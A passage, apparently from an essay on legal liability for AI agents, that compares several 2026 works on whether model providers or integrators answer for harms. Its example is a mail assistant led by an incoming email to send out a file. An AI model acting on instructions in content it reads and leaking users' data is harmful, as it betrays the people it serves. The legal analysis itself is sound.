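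Integrators choose the tools, permissions and customers. *Regulating AI Agents* accepts that a provider can't foresee every risk that will arise in a particular scaffold. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further and argues that whoever receives an output is responsible for deciding whether to accept it. On that view, the scaffold is responsible for acting on the model's proposal to send the file. But by the same principle the model is responsible for how it treats the email, so the provider isn't cleared. Because the principle describes causal responsibility among components, a court would still have to decide what each company owed.

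*Delegation Rights* (2026) would place responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent, monitor or control the risk. The integrator would be mainly responsible for the mail assistant's leak, because it could easily have restricted the send tool. The provider may be responsible when a summary leaves out the important message.

*Law at the Speed of AI* also ties liability to control of each layer, and argues that an integrator shouldn't be responsible for layers it can't control, even if a contract names it as owner of the whole system. This is a sensible limit on one-sided terms. The integrator would still pay for an open send tool, but a provider that had promised a resistant model could not pass on the cost of breaking that promise.
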